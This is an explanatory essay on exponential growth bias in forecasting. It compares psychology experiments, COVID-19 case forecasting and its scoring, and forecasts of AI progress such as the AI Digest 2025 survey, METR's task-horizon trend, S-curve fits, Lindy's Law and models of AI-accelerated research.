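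Unlike Levy and Tasoff, Wagenaar and Sagaria thought people extrapolate at a constant percentage rate, but one that is much too low. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) found that people typically applied less than a fifth of the true exponent. For the pollution index, that means treating growth of 170% a year as roughly 20%. A longer series did not help. Falling series were easier, and *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* found that about a quarter of participants extrapolated them correctly.

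If Wagenaar and Sagaria are right, people should go wrong from the first period onwards. Levy and Tasoff found that three-quarters of their participants got a single period exactly right, which favours Levy and Tasoff's formula. But they told participants the interest rate, while Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants had to work out the growth rate from a few numbers. AI forecasters also have to work out the growth rate, since nobody can tell them what it will be next year.

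The 1975 result also depends on counting answers below 22,000 as wrong, which assumes that the index keeps growing at the same rate. The last value participants saw was about 148, so this would mean a roughly 150-fold rise in five years. A participant could reasonably have given a low number because she thought no real pollution index could rise that much, and the experiment can't distinguish her from someone who got the arithmetic wrong.

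### Coronavirus cases in March 2020

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans, each with different participants. The studies ran in the second half of March 2020, while cases were doubling about every three days.

In the first study, people guessed the number of known US cases on each of the five previous days. The average guesses rose in almost a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth over the period by 45.7%. Conservatives understated it more than liberals did. The study tested memory as well as arithmetic, because someone who had seen the latest count but forgotten how small the earlier ones were would also have understated the growth.

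In the second study, half of the participants received a three-sentence warning that the virus spreads faster each day and that US cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses followed the true curve more closely, though still imperfectly, and they supported social distancing more than the other participants did.

The third study isolates compounding better than the other two. Everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then forecast the number 15 days ahead. Half gave only the final number. The other half first estimated the number for every third day, so that each step was one doubling, and their final estimates were 173% higher. Both groups had the same information, so a wrong starting value or growth rate can't explain the difference. The participants who forecast in steps were also more supportive of distancing and a lockdown, but the researchers asked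 for opinions right after the exercise, so it is unknown whether the effect lasted or changed anyone's behaviour.

Earlier researchers had mostly found the bias hard to correct. Lammers and colleagues suggest that their instructions worked because the virus was a personal threat and constantly in the news. AI has also been in the news a lot, but few people feel as immediately threatened by it, so the same instructions might be less effective.

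### Doubling times and charts

The wording of a growth rate affects how well people extrapolate it. For *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) gave 459 students at Swiss universities, none in science or engineering, a made-up epidemic that started with 974 cases. Some students read that cases grew by 26% a day, and others that cases doubled every three days, which is the same rate. The researchers asked some to estimate the number of cases after 30 days and others to estimate how long it would take to reach a million, all without using calculators.

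| Growth stated as | Question | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who underestimated growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26% a day | Cases in 30 days | about 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Cases in 30 days | about 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |
| 26% a day | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 21% |

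In Levy and Tasoff's formula, the median answer of 15,000 corresponds to a value of about 0.3 for a, and the answer of 256,000 to about 0.75. Students can double a number ten times in their heads much more easily than multiply it by 1.26 thirty times. Students who knew about the bias still showed it.

The median student answered the question about time correctly with either wording. Part of this improvement comes from the units, because at this growth rate an answer that is three days too late corresponds to a factor-of-two error in cases. But the share of students who underestimated growth also fell by almost half or more, which the change of units does not explain. Someone asking about AI could copy both features by giving the doubling time of the task horizon and asking when the horizon will reach a month of work, instead of asking how long the horizon will be in two years.

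Results on charts are less consistent. Charts of AI progress often use a logarithmic vertical axis, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues, 2021), 122 volunteers saw the first 20 days of invented epidemics and estimated the number of cases on day 30. Their estimates were more accurate with logarithmic charts. They were least accurate with ordinary charts whose axis ran up to 10,000, which squeezed the early growth into the bottom of the picture. *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022), a study of 521 people, also found less underestimation on a logarithmic scale.

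*The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (Romano, Sotis and colleagues, 2020) found the opposite. About 2,000 US residents saw a chart of US deaths up to 18 April 2020, on either an ordinary or a logarithmic scale, and predicted the total a week later. The actual total was 54,256, and the researchers counted predictions between roughly 49,000 and 63,000 as accurate. Their regression results imply that about 41% of people who saw the ordinary chart were accurate, compared with 30% of those who saw the logarithmic one, who tended to predict too many deaths. In the experiment behind *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment*, lay people also predicted growth less accurately from logarithmic charts, and they saw COVID-19 as less dangerous. Romano and colleagues also mention a Canadian study in which the scale made no difference.

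Two differences between the experiments probably explain much of the disagreement. Hutzler and colleagues, unlike Romano and colleagues, taught their volunteers how logarithmic charts work beforehand. The invented epidemics also grew by 31% to 38% a day on average, while US deaths in that week of April grew by about 5% a day, which is close enough to a straight line over seven days that people who extrapolate in straight lines do well. So a chart that corrects the bias early in an epidemic can cause overestimates later, when growth slows, and the same could happen with AI.

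### The comparison with early 2020

In September 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, published the essay *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. He compared talk of an AI bubble with the first weeks of the pandemic, when politicians and journalists still treated a global outbreak as a remote possibility although the growth in cases already pointed to one. He argued that people see AI systems make mistakes and conclude that the systems will never do the work well, without looking at how fast they are improving. His main evidence was the growth of METR's task horizon. Other commentators have made the same comparison.

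The argument holds only if some important measure of AI is growing exponentially and will keep doing so long enough to matter. The measure must also track what people care about, as case counts tracked the danger of the virus. And the sceptics must be doubtful because they misjudge exponential growth, not because they have reasons to reject the other premises.

The comparison's criticism depends on the last premise, which has the least support. The experiments make it plausible for people who rarely think about AI. Someone who tried a chatbot in 2024, found it unreliable and has since assumed slow improvement resembles the Americans who projected case counts in a straight line. The premise fits the published critics less well. Ramez Naam, for example, disputes what the benchmark charts measure, and someone can do that while calculating exponential growth correctly.

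Some people who were wrong in early 2020 may still have understood exponential growth. Health authorities had contained SARS, a related virus, in 2003. An official who expected the same to happen again would have forecast few cases because she was wrong about how the new virus spreads. In hindsight, her forecast looks the same as one from an official who misjudged exponential growth.

Schrittwieser's comparison also uses a case in which exponential growth continued. People remember early 2020 because those who extrapolated were right, but few remember who wrongly extrapolated the many smaller outbreaks that health workers stopped or that died out. Predicting that AI growth will last requires evidence about AI itself, such as how long companies can keep raising their spending on computing power.

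### The AI Digest survey for 2025

A survey with known outcomes offers a partial test. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about trends in AI, asked 421 people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of that year. Epoch AI later compared their answers with the outcomes. The survey's measures included RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning problems on which a score of 1 matches human experts, and SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well AI fixes bugs in real software.

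| Measure | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after OpenAI announced o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
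| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Most respondents were not sceptics. The AI Digest recruited them through its newsletter and posts on X, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters saw a more than 10% chance that this would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. The survey can therefore show whether people who expect fast growth still guess too low, but not whether sceptics misjudge growth.

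Respondents clearly underestimated only revenue and the Cybench score. Of the five median test-score forecasts, two were almost exact, the OSWorld forecast was somewhat low, and the SWE-bench Verified forecast was too high. Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. Only 58% of the revenue ranges contained it, the lowest share for any question. For the test scores, the share was 70% to 87%.

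People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the test scores about as accurately as people who expected them later. If the two groups differed mainly in how well they understood exponential growth, the first group should have done better. Epoch AI points out that they may disagree less about how fast scores will rise than about what high scores mean.

Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65% for models acting on their own, and OpenAI raised both. The forecast for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks was only 30%, and OpenAI raised that rating too. Many respondents had doubted that a model could give people with only basic training much help in making such weapons. They underestimated what the models could teach someone,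 but they had no curve to extrapolate.

### Why the revenue forecast was too low

Revenue is the best quantity in the survey for looking for exponential growth bias, because it grew very fast and has no upper limit. A revenue forecast can be too low because the starting value is out of date, the assumed growth rate is too low, or the forecaster compounds the growth wrongly. Only the compounding error is exponential growth bias in Levy and Tasoff's sense.

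The survey form's starting value for combined revenue, $4.7 billion, was out of date because it used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. By the end of that year, the three companies' combined revenue was about $6.4 billion. A respondent who knew the exact growth rate for 2025 and applied it to the form's figure would have forecast about $22 billion, which was $8 billion too low.

The assumed growth rate was also too low. Many of the respondents who explained their forecasts expected revenue to grow two- to threefold a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

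On a simple calculation, the two errors were about equally large. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the figure on the form. That growth was too low by a factor of 1.4 and the starting value was too low by a factor of 1.36, which together made the forecast too low by a factor of 1.9. But the split depends on what respondents had in mind. Someone who noticed that the figure dated from August, and applied growth of 2.5 times a year over the 16 months to December 2025, would also have arrived at $16 billion, and their whole error would come from the growth rate.

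Errors in compounding probably had little to do with the low revenue forecasts. Someone who expects revenue to triple in a year multiplies only once to forecast a year ahead, and Levy and Tasoff's formula allows no error over one period. The bias could have affected respondents who thought in months. Revenue grew by about 14% a month in 2025, and adding up twelve months of 14% without compounding gives a factor of 2.7. From the correct starting value, that would be about $17 billion, which is close to the median forecast, so the bias remains a possible explanation. But every respondent who mentioned a growth rate gave it per year, though this evidence is thin because only 33 people explained their revenue forecasts.

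Wagenaar and Sagaria might still have called this exponential growth bias, since in their account people underestimate the growth rate in the data. The revenue forecasters seem to have done something more defensible: they assumed recent growth would continue, but it sped up. A baseline that extended the trend would have failed in the same way, and teaching the forecasters about exponential growth would not have helped. More recent revenue figures would have helped, as would some knowledge of what the companies were about to sell.

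The FrontierMath forecasts show how much a forecast can depend on its starting value. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual score among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The two groups differed mainly in whether they had seen the o3 result.

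The lay people in the UK survey of April 2020 probably started from confirmed cases when they forecast infections, so they probably had the same problem. A starting value several times too low makes the forecast several times too low, even if the compounding is perfect.

### Scores with an upper limit

Four of the survey's test scores are percentages of tasks solved, so they can't grow exponentially for long. A model that solves 35% of the Cybench tasks can double its score once, to 70%, but a second doubling would take it to 140%. These scores usually follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as only the hardest tasks are left. RE-Bench scores aren't percentages, but their average is also limited, to about 1.8, and some respondents forecast scores above that.

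Because scores cannot exceed 100%, these tests cannot easily reveal exponential growth bias. A forecast of 62% can be at most 38 points too low, however fast the underlying ability grows. The respondents' good record on test scores is therefore weak evidence that they understand exponential growth, and better evidence that they knew the tests and the companies' plans.

Percentages can also make an error look smaller than it was. The odds of success (the share of tasks solved divided by the share not solved) have no upper limit and can grow exponentially even while the score levels off. On Cybench the odds rose more than eightfold, from 35:65 to 82:18, while the median forecast of 62% implied that they would triple. By this measure, the Cybench forecast was at least as far off as the revenue forecast. Respondents' written reasons again suggest causes other than bad arithmetic. Some did not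 extrapolate the existing trend at all, and others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because the scores would attract scrutiny.

On SWE-bench Verified, respondents instead overestimated progress. Several forecast a score close to the maximum, arguing that scores rise steeply once they start climbing and that companies were training their models specifically for this test. The best score at the end of the year was 80.9%. Epoch AI found the shortfall puzzling because models had collectively solved 87% of the problems at least once.

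Unlike these scores, revenue, chip spending and METR's task horizon have no built-in maximum, so exponential growth bias is most likely to matter for them. The task horizon also has its own measurement problems.

### Forecasts that were too high

The XPT participants expected too much progress in both green hydrogen and carbon capture. On carbon capture, the superforecasters' median was 32 times the actual amount and the experts' was 60 times. Both errors are much larger, as ratios, than the error for AI revenue. Some of the same people gave AI too little chance of reaching the test scores it reached, so a general inability to picture fast growth can't explain both results.

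Respondents to the AI Digest survey also overestimated, on a smaller scale, how much public concern would grow. The share of Americans who named technology as the country's main problem rose by about half, while the median respondent expected it to grow four- or fivefold. Respondents expected public opinion to change as fast as the technology, and some thought job losses and safety worries would cause a surge in concern.

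Doubling every forecast to correct for the bias would improve some forecasts and worsen others. It would raise the survey's revenue forecast to $32 billion, close to the actual $30.4 billion. But it would also raise the public concern forecast to 4%, more than six times the outcome, and make the superforecasters' carbon capture estimate 64 times too high. The correction is reasonable where the records already show steady growth and the forecaster has ignored it or compounded it wrongly. Revenue had such a record, but carbon capture was still tiny, and its forecasters were betting that fast growth was about to begin.

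## When growth slows, stops or speeds up

The standard reply to comparisons between AI and early 2020 is that epidemics stop growing. In March 2020, US cases doubled every three days, and at that rate 1,000 cases would have grown to more than the US population within eight weeks. Extrapolating the curve worked for a short time, but by May it would have given absurd answers. Hardly anyone thinks AI can grow at its present rate forever. The two sides disagree about whether forecasters can tell when the rate will change. Epidemiologists have tried to predict such changes many times, and researchers have scored their forecasts.

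### Why epidemics turn

Epidemiologists describe growth with the reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. If R is 1.5, then 1,000 infected people infect 1,500 others, who infect 2,250 more. If R is below 1, each round of infections is smaller than the one before, so cases peak when R falls below 1.

R falls partly because fewer people remain susceptible, meaning able to catch the virus. Suppose each infected person would infect three others in a population with no immunity. Once two-thirds of people are immune, two of those three infections no longer happen, and R is 1.

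Changes in behaviour can turn an epidemic much sooner. As a rough formula:

R = R without immunity or precautions × share still susceptible × contact relative to normal

With an initial R of 3, 80% of people susceptible and contact at half the normal level, R is 1.2 and cases grow. If contact drops a little further, to 40% of normal, R is 0.96 and cases fall. In the Australian state of Victoria, the mid-2020 wave peaked on 3 August, when nearly everyone was still susceptible.

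New variants push R back up. A variant may spread more easily, or it may infect people whose immunity protected them against earlier variants, as Omicron did in the winter of 2021–22. Those people are then in effect susceptible again.

### Case forecasts at the turning points

A simple way to forecast cases is to estimate R from recent data and assume it stays the same. The table shows what happens if R instead falls by 0.2 a week. It starts from 1,000 weekly cases and, for simplicity, uses one week for each round of infections.

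| Weeks ahead | Actual R | Forecast with R fixed at 1.5 | Actual cases | Forecast too high by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0% |
| 2 | 1.3 | 2,250 | 1,950 | 15% |
| 3 | 1.1 | 3,375 | 2,145 | 57% |
| 4 | 0.9 | 5,063 | 1,931 | 162% |

The forecaster estimated the starting R perfectly, so better data on current cases would not have helped. She needed to know how people and governments would respond to the rise. *Prediction of daily new COVID-19 cases* names this response as the main difficulty in predicting a peak, because nobody knows how much a given intervention lowers transmission. Only three of the 26 models in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) allowed for behaviour to change during the forecast period.

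Lopez and colleagues scored 9.7 million forecasts of weekly US cases from August 2020 to December 2021. Coverage, the share of outcomes inside the 95% intervals, dropped below 50% while cases were growing in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. In November 2020, even the Hub's ensemble had less than 50% coverage across the states one week ahead. The CDC posted its last case forecasts in December 2021, as Omicron spread, and in most places the count fell outside the 95% interval at every horizon from one to four weeks.

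Teams generally forecast too few cases during rises and too many during declines. They most often predicted a further increase for weeks when cases peaked, but most teams' forecasts for those weeks were still too low because they had underestimated the climb. The "no change" baseline beat most teams during both rises and declines, which Lopez and colleagues attribute entirely to its wider ranges. Only one team reached at least 90% coverage at the national, state and county levels, and it stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta wave.

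*Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* (Moss, Tobin and colleagues, 2026) evaluates about 100,000 forecasts of daily cases that the same team produced for the Australian government, covering July 2020 to December 2022. Forecasts made two to four weeks before a peak were more often too low than too high, and those made within a week of the peak tended to be too high. In the first Omicron wave, the forecasts put the peaks about two weeks too late. Before and during the Delta wave, almost exactly half of outcomes fell inside the 50% intervals. Coverage was much worse in the first Omicron wave and recovered afterwards.

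Australian forecasters had far less trouble with Delta than American ones did, probably because Australian states were still suppressing outbreaks and most had few cases. A new variant therefore does not ruin forecasts unless it also brings rapid change. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that influenza forecasts also became less accurate when hospital admissions changed quickly. Four weeks ahead, the US ensemble's 95% intervals contained the actual value 84% of the time in one season and 78% in the other.

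The Australian team did predict one turning point before it showed in the case counts. On 11 June 2022 it forecast declines everywhere, in line with recent cases. Five days later it received genomic data from New South Wales, which showed how much faster the BA.5 variant spread than the variants it was replacing. In its next forecasts the team predicted increases everywhere, and cases began to rise later that month.

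Total case counts can hide the growth of a new variant. Suppose an old variant infects 10,000 people a week and a new one infects 100. If weekly infections with the old variant fall by 20% each week while those with the new one double, total weekly cases fall for four weeks, from 10,100 to about 5,700, then climb back above 9,000 over the next two. Forecasters who count the variants separately can see the rise coming from the start.

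### Telling an exponential from an S-curve

Growth that levels off often follows a logistic curve, the most common kind of sigmoid or S-shaped curve. Its percentage growth rate falls in proportion to how much of its ceiling it has reached. Early on it is almost identical to an exponential:

logistic curve ÷ matching exponential = 1 − share of the ceiling reached

At 10% of its ceiling, a logistic curve is only 10% below the exponential curve it follows early on. It is steepest at half its ceiling, the inflection point, and each increase after that is smaller than the last.

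| Share of ceiling reached | Gap below the exponential | Time to the inflection point, in early doubling times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1% | 6.6 |
| 10% | 10% | 3.2 |
| 25% | 25% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

A 10% gap is too small to detect in case counts, which health departments revise for weeks, or in task horizons, which METR estimates from a few hundred tasks. Yet when the gap reaches 10%, the inflection point is only about three doublings away, which is about ten days for something that doubles every three days and 13 months for something that doubles every four months.

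During the pandemic, Constance Crozier made an animated chart showing how unreliable estimates of an S-curve are while the curve is still rising. In *Constance Crozier*, swyx adds that people who write viral essays about exponentials tend to have moved on by the time growth flattens.

### An S-curve for the task horizon

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data fit an S-curve at least as well as an exponential. They used the task horizons of 15 models, each among the best of its time, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. METR had also tried an S-curve and found an inflection point far in the future, but Ge and colleagues estimated that it had passed on 6 June 2025.

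Ge and colleagues' sigmoid had an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but they warn that this comparison is not fair. METR fitted its curve to the logarithm of the task horizon, so it minimised approximate percentage errors. Ge and colleagues fitted theirs to the horizon itself, which gives nearly all the weight to the last few models, and then compared the two curves on that same scale. The sigmoid also has an extra parameter, and they tested both curves on the data used to fit them.

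They also proposed an explanation for why growth had looked exponential:

task horizon = constant × base ability × (1 + constant × reasoning ability)

Base ability is what a language model can do without working through a problem step by step. Reasoning ability comes from training models to do that, which became common after OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. Each ability follows its own sigmoid. Ge and colleagues proved that a product of sigmoids whose inflection points are spread over time grows roughly exponentially until the last inflection point, then levels off. They estimated that base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning ability would pass its own in June 2026. Progress would then flatten without another breakthrough of similar size.

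Later models quickly ruled out the simple sigmoid. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so this one allowed the task horizon to at most double from its June 2025 level. On METR's revised task suite, GPT-5, released that August, had a horizon of 214 minutes. If GPT-5 was on the curve, the ceiling was at most about seven hours. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March, at 16 hours or more. The revised suite differs from the one Ge and colleagues used, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

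These results provide much less evidence about the model with two abilities, because its projections were close to METR's exponential until July 2026. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress remained exponential on tasks whose results a computer can check. That is evidence against a plateau from mid-2026, although a few months of data cannot rule out the start of a slowdown.

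The models did worse on tasks that required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, from June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Growth can therefore continue on one measure while lagging on another. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) separately raises statistical doubts about METR's method.

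### How long a trend should last

Scott Alexander replied to the S-curve argument in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). He accepts that every exponential ends, but objects that people keep predicting the end will come right when they are writing. The UN has repeatedly forecast that falling birth rates were about to level off, and energy forecasters have done the same with the growth of solar power. He puts the paper by Ge and colleagues first in his list of such mistakes.

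In all his examples, forecasters expected a trend to end sooner than it did. The XPT forecasts of green hydrogen and carbon capture erred the other way, and he mentions in his essay that the airspeed record stopped rising at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. A fair test would count every trend that somebody extrapolated, but nobody seems to have done this for technology as a whole.

For a trend that nobody understands, Alexander recommends Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted for a given time will probably last about as long again. In its simplest form:

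chance that the trend ends within t more years = t ÷ (age + t)

If the length of a trend follows a Pareto distribution, its chance of ending soon depends only on its age. A seven-year-old trend would then have a 22% chance (2 ÷ 9) of ending within two more years and a 50% chance of ending within seven more. Alexander himself is unsure what this means for AI.

In the formula, seven years is the median remaining life. Alexander also says "on average", and if seven years is the mean, the matching Pareto distribution gives 1 − (7/9)², or about 40%. The age is just as uncertain, because it depends on which trend the forecaster means. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes METR's estimates that the task horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 but every 131 days since 2023, so the faster trend is much younger.

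| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017, when Alexander dates GPT-1 | 9 years | 18% |
| 2019, his start of the "scaling era" | 7 years | 22% |
| 2023, when METR's faster estimate begins | 3.4 years | 37% |
| September 2024, the first reasoning model | 1.7 years | 55% |

The formula also assumes that people ask about a trend at a random point in its life. They probably ask more often after a run of striking results, and nobody knows whether such runs tend to come early or late. Lindy's Law applies to any change in the trend, so the 22% includes the chance that growth speeds up. The figure is best read as a rough sign that a change within two years is a real possibility but not likely.

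### What limits growth

Alexander says that forecasters should rely on Lindy's Law only when they do not understand the process, and gives epidemics as an example of one they do understand. Epidemiologists understand epidemics only in part. They know why growth ends and can use antibody surveys to estimate how many people are still susceptible, but they predicted that the first Omicron peaks in Australia would come two weeks later than they did, because vaccines protected less well than they had assumed, people got tested less consistently and school holidays reduced contact.

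AI forecasters know less than epidemic forecasters about the upper limit on growth, but more about some of the inputs. An epidemic uses up susceptible people as it grows, whereas training a better AI model does not use up the chips. Progress depends on how fast companies can add computing power, electricity, money and training data. If these run short, growth slows but does not necessarily stop.

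The clearest estimates are for computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that the task horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of computing power. OpenAI's projections of its spending on computing up to 2030 imply slower growth, and the paper finds that this would delay each milestone, with longer delays for longer tasks and higher success rates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of horizon growth (plausible range 31% to 71%) and more computing power accounts for the rest.

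Suppose the task horizon doubles every four months and the growth rate of computing power halves. If the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of computing power, the doubling time becomes eight months. If computing power accounts for only 54% of the horizon's growth and algorithms keep improving at the same rate, the doubling time becomes about five and a half months. A forecaster could therefore know exactly how many chips companies will buy and still be this uncertain about the doubling time.

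Money sets a limit that is easy to calculate. A company that spends $10 billion on computing this year and doubles its spending annually would spend more than $1 trillion seven years from now, which few investors or customers could support. The limit set by data is harder to estimate. Alexander points out that researchers have kept finding new ways to generate training data whenever the supply seemed to run out, and nobody knows how long they can continue.

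### AI research that AI speeds up

Epidemics have no clear counterpart to the possibility that AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes it with a reproduction number of its own:

R(AI) = (gain × share that gets through) ÷ rate at which research gets harder

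The gain is how much a better AI system raises the productivity of later research. Only a share of it takes effect, because people still have to check results, run experiments and train the next system. If the gain is 0.6, half of it takes effect and the hardening rate is 0.4, R(AI) is 0.75, and the effect of each improvement fades. If 90% takes effect, R(AI) is 1.35, and each improvement leads to larger ones. The time between one AI system and its successor is like the time between one infection and the next, because improvements can multiply by at most R(AI) in each cycle.

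In this model, R(AI) can pass 1 before anyone notices faster progress, and progress can be fast while R(AI) is below 1, so a chart of the task horizon cannot show whether R(AI) is above 1. R(AI) can also fall below 1 again as research gets harder, just as an epidemic slows when it runs out of susceptible people. Burtsev presents his scenarios as illustrations, not forecasts. The best available estimate is a rough calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which suggests that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration by itself but is getting stronger.

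There is already some evidence of a speed-up. METR reviewed internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. METR saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold back progress in the next 12 months, but was not confident about this either.

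The evidence is hard to check because Anthropic removed most of what METR considered its most useful evidence from the public report, saying that it could help other developers. METR also warned that its measure covers easily verified tasks, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up. A doubling of speed is compatible with the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, since AI can speed up research without each gain producing a larger one.

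Much of the speed-up shows only in models that Anthropic had not released. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that the rate had not changed apart from one jump. Outside forecasters are in the same position as the Australian team before it received the genomic data. Thezvi also reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

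### What a forecaster can assume

For one or two doublings ahead, the best central forecast is that the trend continues. COVID-19 forecasters were most accurate one week ahead, before R had time to change much. The equivalent period for the task horizon is a few months. Even then, forecast ranges based on how well a curve fitted past data are likely to be too narrow, as the ranges for case forecasts were in every large US wave.

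Forecasts for a year or more ahead should allow for growth to slow down or speed up. Suppose the task horizon is 16 hours and has been doubling every four months. At that pace, it would be 128 hours a year later, or about three weeks of full-time work. If the doubling time immediately lengthened to eight months, the horizon would be 45 hours, and if it shortened to two months, the horizon would be 1,024 hours, or about half a year of work. A forecaster who gives each change a 20% chance should therefore have an 80% interval of roughly 45 to 1,000 hours.

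The shape of a growth curve alone is not enough to date a turning point. A forecast that growth will stop by 2028 needs a specific limit, such as a fall in spending on computing, and a reason to expect it by then. A forecast of ever-faster growth needs evidence that each generation of AI speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of research slows it down. AI companies hold most of the data that could settle either claim, so outsiders' forecasts will improve mainly when those companies publish more of it.

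## Combining many forecasts

A forecaster who cannot tell when growth will change can at least avoid relying on one person's guess. The CDC published a combined forecast of COVID-19 deaths during the pandemic, and surveys about AI usually report the median answer. Combining forecasts nearly eliminates some kinds of error but does not reduce others.

### Why averaging helps

Suppose several people forecast a number and someone takes the mean of their answers. The result obeys an exact identity:

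squared error of the crowd = average individual squared error − spread of the forecasts

The average squared error of the individual forecasts equals the squared error of the crowd's mean plus the spread, which is the average squared distance between each forecast and that mean. This follows from splitting each person's error into two parts, their forecast minus the mean and the mean minus the truth. When the errors are squared and averaged, the cross term drops out because forecasts above the mean balance those below it.

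The table applies the identity to two crowds of five people when the true answer is 100.

| Forecasts | Crowd's mean | Average individual squared error | Spread | Crowd's squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60, 80, 100, 120, 140 | 100 | 800 | 800 | 0 |
| 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 60 | 1,800 | 200 | 1,600 |

Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that people share. The group that guessed between 60 and 140 had guesses on both sides of the true value, so their errors cancelled. The group that guessed between 40 and 80 were all too low, so averaging barely helped.

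Because the spread is never negative, the mean's squared error can't be larger than the average squared error of its members. The best member can still easily do better than the mean. In the low crowd, the person who guessed 80 had a squared error of 400, a quarter of the crowd mean's, but nobody could have picked her out beforehand.

The identity also suggests how large a crowd needs to be. Suppose each person's error has a part that everyone shares and a part unrelated to anyone else's. On average, a crowd of four removes three-quarters of the squared error from the unrelated part and a crowd of ten removes 90%, but adding people does not reduce the shared part.

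### Ensembles of computer models

The US Hub's ensemble easily beat the "no change" baseline when forecasting deaths one to four weeks ahead, but it was only slightly better than the best individual models. Cramer and colleagues give it a relative WIS of 0.61, against 0.63 and 0.64 for the next two models. Its advantage was that nobody had to know in advance which individual models would do best. It produced the single best forecast less often than any other model, but it was the only one that beat the baseline in all 55 places it covered.

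The European Hub repeated the exercise for 32 countries from March 2021 to March 2022. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson et al., 2023) reports that the ensemble's median score was 0.71 relative to a similar baseline, while the individual models' median was 1.04, slightly worse than assuming no change. The ensemble beat 83% of the individual models' scores for cases and 91% for deaths.

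The forecast horizon mattered much more for cases than for deaths. The ensemble's score for cases worsened from 0.62 one week ahead to 0.90 four weeks ahead, losing most of its advantage over the baseline. Its score for deaths worsened only from 0.69 to 0.76. Sherratt and colleagues point out that one infection leads to the next in less than a week, so a case forecast more than two weeks ahead holds only if transmission and testing stay stable. Deaths follow infections after a longer and more variable delay, which smooths the death curve and gives forecasters some warning.

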